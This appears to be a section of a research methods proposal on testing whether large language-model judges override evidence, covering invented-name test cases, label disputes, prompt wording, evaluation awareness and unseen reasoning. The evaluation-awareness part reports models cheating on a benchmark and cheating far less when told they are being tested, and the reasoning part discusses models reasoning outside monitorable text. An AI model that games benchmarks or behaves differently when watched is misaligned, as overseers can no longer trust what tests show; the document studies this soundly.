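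The next step is to give the museum an invented name, so that the judge can't remember its closing day but can still apply the principle. *MemoReason* provides a careful method for making such cases. Tighidet and colleagues marked the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia extracts and wrote rules for replacing them, so that totals still added up and events stayed in order. They produced ten invented versions of each extract and searched the web to check that the new names didn't belong to anything real.

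A researcher should also ask each judge the question without the record. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) did this with invented passages, to confirm that its model could only guess, and with real facts, to confirm that the model knew them before the experiment contradicted them. In the museum cases, however, a judge that has never heard of the museum will probably still guess Monday, which would confirm that it knows the principle. Its guesses should be no better than chance only for details such as the room number.

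Invented names also make reading harder. All nine models that Tighidet and colleagues tested lost 6.5 to 8.1 points of accuracy on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers. When the models got the invented versions wrong, they gave the real-world answer only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, so most of the errors didn't come from remembered facts. In the proposed test, the recognition check would keep these extra reading errors out of the override rate.

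The researcher should replace every name, because replacing only some can lower accuracy more than replacing them all. In *MemoReason*, accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that in the mixed documents, the models' knowledge of the remaining names conflicted with the altered text.

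### Disputed labels and the wording of the prompt

An apparent override may be a reasonable verdict that the dataset labels as wrong. This risk is high when the label records a preference. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators agreed with each other only 66% of the time in one widely used dataset and 63% in another.

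Agreement among models doesn't establish whether the judges or the label is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a specialised judging model was confident but disagreed with the label. Three language-model judges gave the same verdict as that model 218 times out of 252, compared with about 121 expected if their errors were independent. The paper considers the possibility that the written criterion clearly supported this verdict and the label departed from the criterion. But judges can also make the same mistake. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones, and its majority verdict was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

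The museum cases mostly avoid this difficulty, because the right verdict follows from comparing two days. For longer records, two people who haven't seen the judges' verdicts should separately work out the right verdict using the record and the instructions. The researcher should drop any case on which they disagree.

The wording of the prompt can also change a verdict, as it did in Xu's experiment. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested smaller changes of wording, such as replacing "factually correct" with "accurate". They gave 25 judges each item under two wordings and repeated the prompts unchanged, then calculated:

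effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

A negative result means rewording changed more verdicts than chance variation did. The average was −5.7 percentage points for yes-or-no questions about facts and −18.1 for ratings of coherence from 1 to 5. Reducing the coherence ratings to "high" or "low" brought their average to −7.4, which is another reason to ask for a two-way verdict. Among Qwen3 judges with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, size had no consistent effect.

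The proposed test should use at least two wordings and repeat each one. If the large judge overrides the evidence more often under only one wording, that wording may be the cause. Repeats are needed because a judge that often rates the same prompt differently can seem insensitive to wording. Qwen3-8B gave identical prompts the same coherence rating only 73% of the time, so a new wording had less agreement to disrupt.

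### Suspicion of being tested

A notice with an odd closing day may look like a test of whether the judge follows the notice. If the large judge treats it as one, it may follow the notice more closely than it would in ordinary use, and the experiment would then underestimate the judge's override rate.

Findings conflict on whether larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that test awareness rose predictably with size across several model families, after excluding Qwen models for anomalous results. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such pattern within the families it studied. In two of them, the strongest internal signal of test awareness rose and fell irregularly with size or was weaker in larger models.

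*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the ability to recognise tests rose weakly with model size. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, scores rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning added between 0.05 and 0.17 within a model family, so it could matter more than a tenfold increase in size.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied models acting as agents. Telling the models that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions.

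*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the forum author peralice (2026), reports a tentative result in which a newer model reacted much more strongly than its predecessor to one added line, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The test used a single environment, and the line partly gave away what the benchmark measured, so the result doesn't clearly contradict Hsu and Arnesen.

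To make the test less obvious, the researcher can mix the conflict cases into a larger number of ordinary ones. The researcher can also state the test's real purpose in some prompts and a false one in others, such as testing general knowledge about museums. If the stated purpose changes the large judge's override rate far more than the small judge's, the difference between them in the main experiment may partly reflect how each interpreted the test's purpose.

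### Reasoning that the researcher can't see

A reasoning budget limits only what the judge writes before its verdict. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose initial training makes them better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down. A large judge may therefore reason more than a small one on the same budget, even with written reasoning turned off. If overrides increase with the budget, that is evidence for overreasoning, but if they stay the same, the judge may still be overreasoning without writing it down.

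Open-weight judges are a better choice than commercial models for this part of the test, because the researcher can save everything they write and cut it off at a chosen length. *Beyond Training* (2026), which checked companies' documentation in May 2026, reports that OpenAI provided summaries of its models' reasoning and a token count, but not the reasoning itself. Some Claude models omitted the reasoning by default, and under Anthropic's adaptive setting the amount of reasoning was set by the model for each request. The predictions in the table concern changes in verdicts, so testing them doesn't require trusting the judge's account of its reasoning.

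### Differences in training between sizes

Two models of different sizes in the same family may also differ in training. A developer may train the small model to imitate the large one, or use different data for the later stages of training. Even the same kind of training can affect models differently. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, instruction tuning improved test recognition by 0.17 in one model with 9 billion parameters, while the smallest gain was 0.05. A rise in overrides from the small judge to the large one could therefore come from training rather than size.

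The best remedy is to give base models of several sizes the same instruction tuning. This removes differences in later training but not in initial training, and it is expensive for the largest models. A cheaper option is to run the test on several existing model families and see whether the trend recurs.

Adding more model sizes from the same family helps less, because models from one developer share data and training methods. When Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this shared background, the uncertainty in their averages grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and two of their four effects no longer clearly exceeded the threshold they set for practical importance. If override rates rose steadily with size among Qwen judges but stayed flat among Llama judges, Qwen's training would be a more likely cause than size alone.
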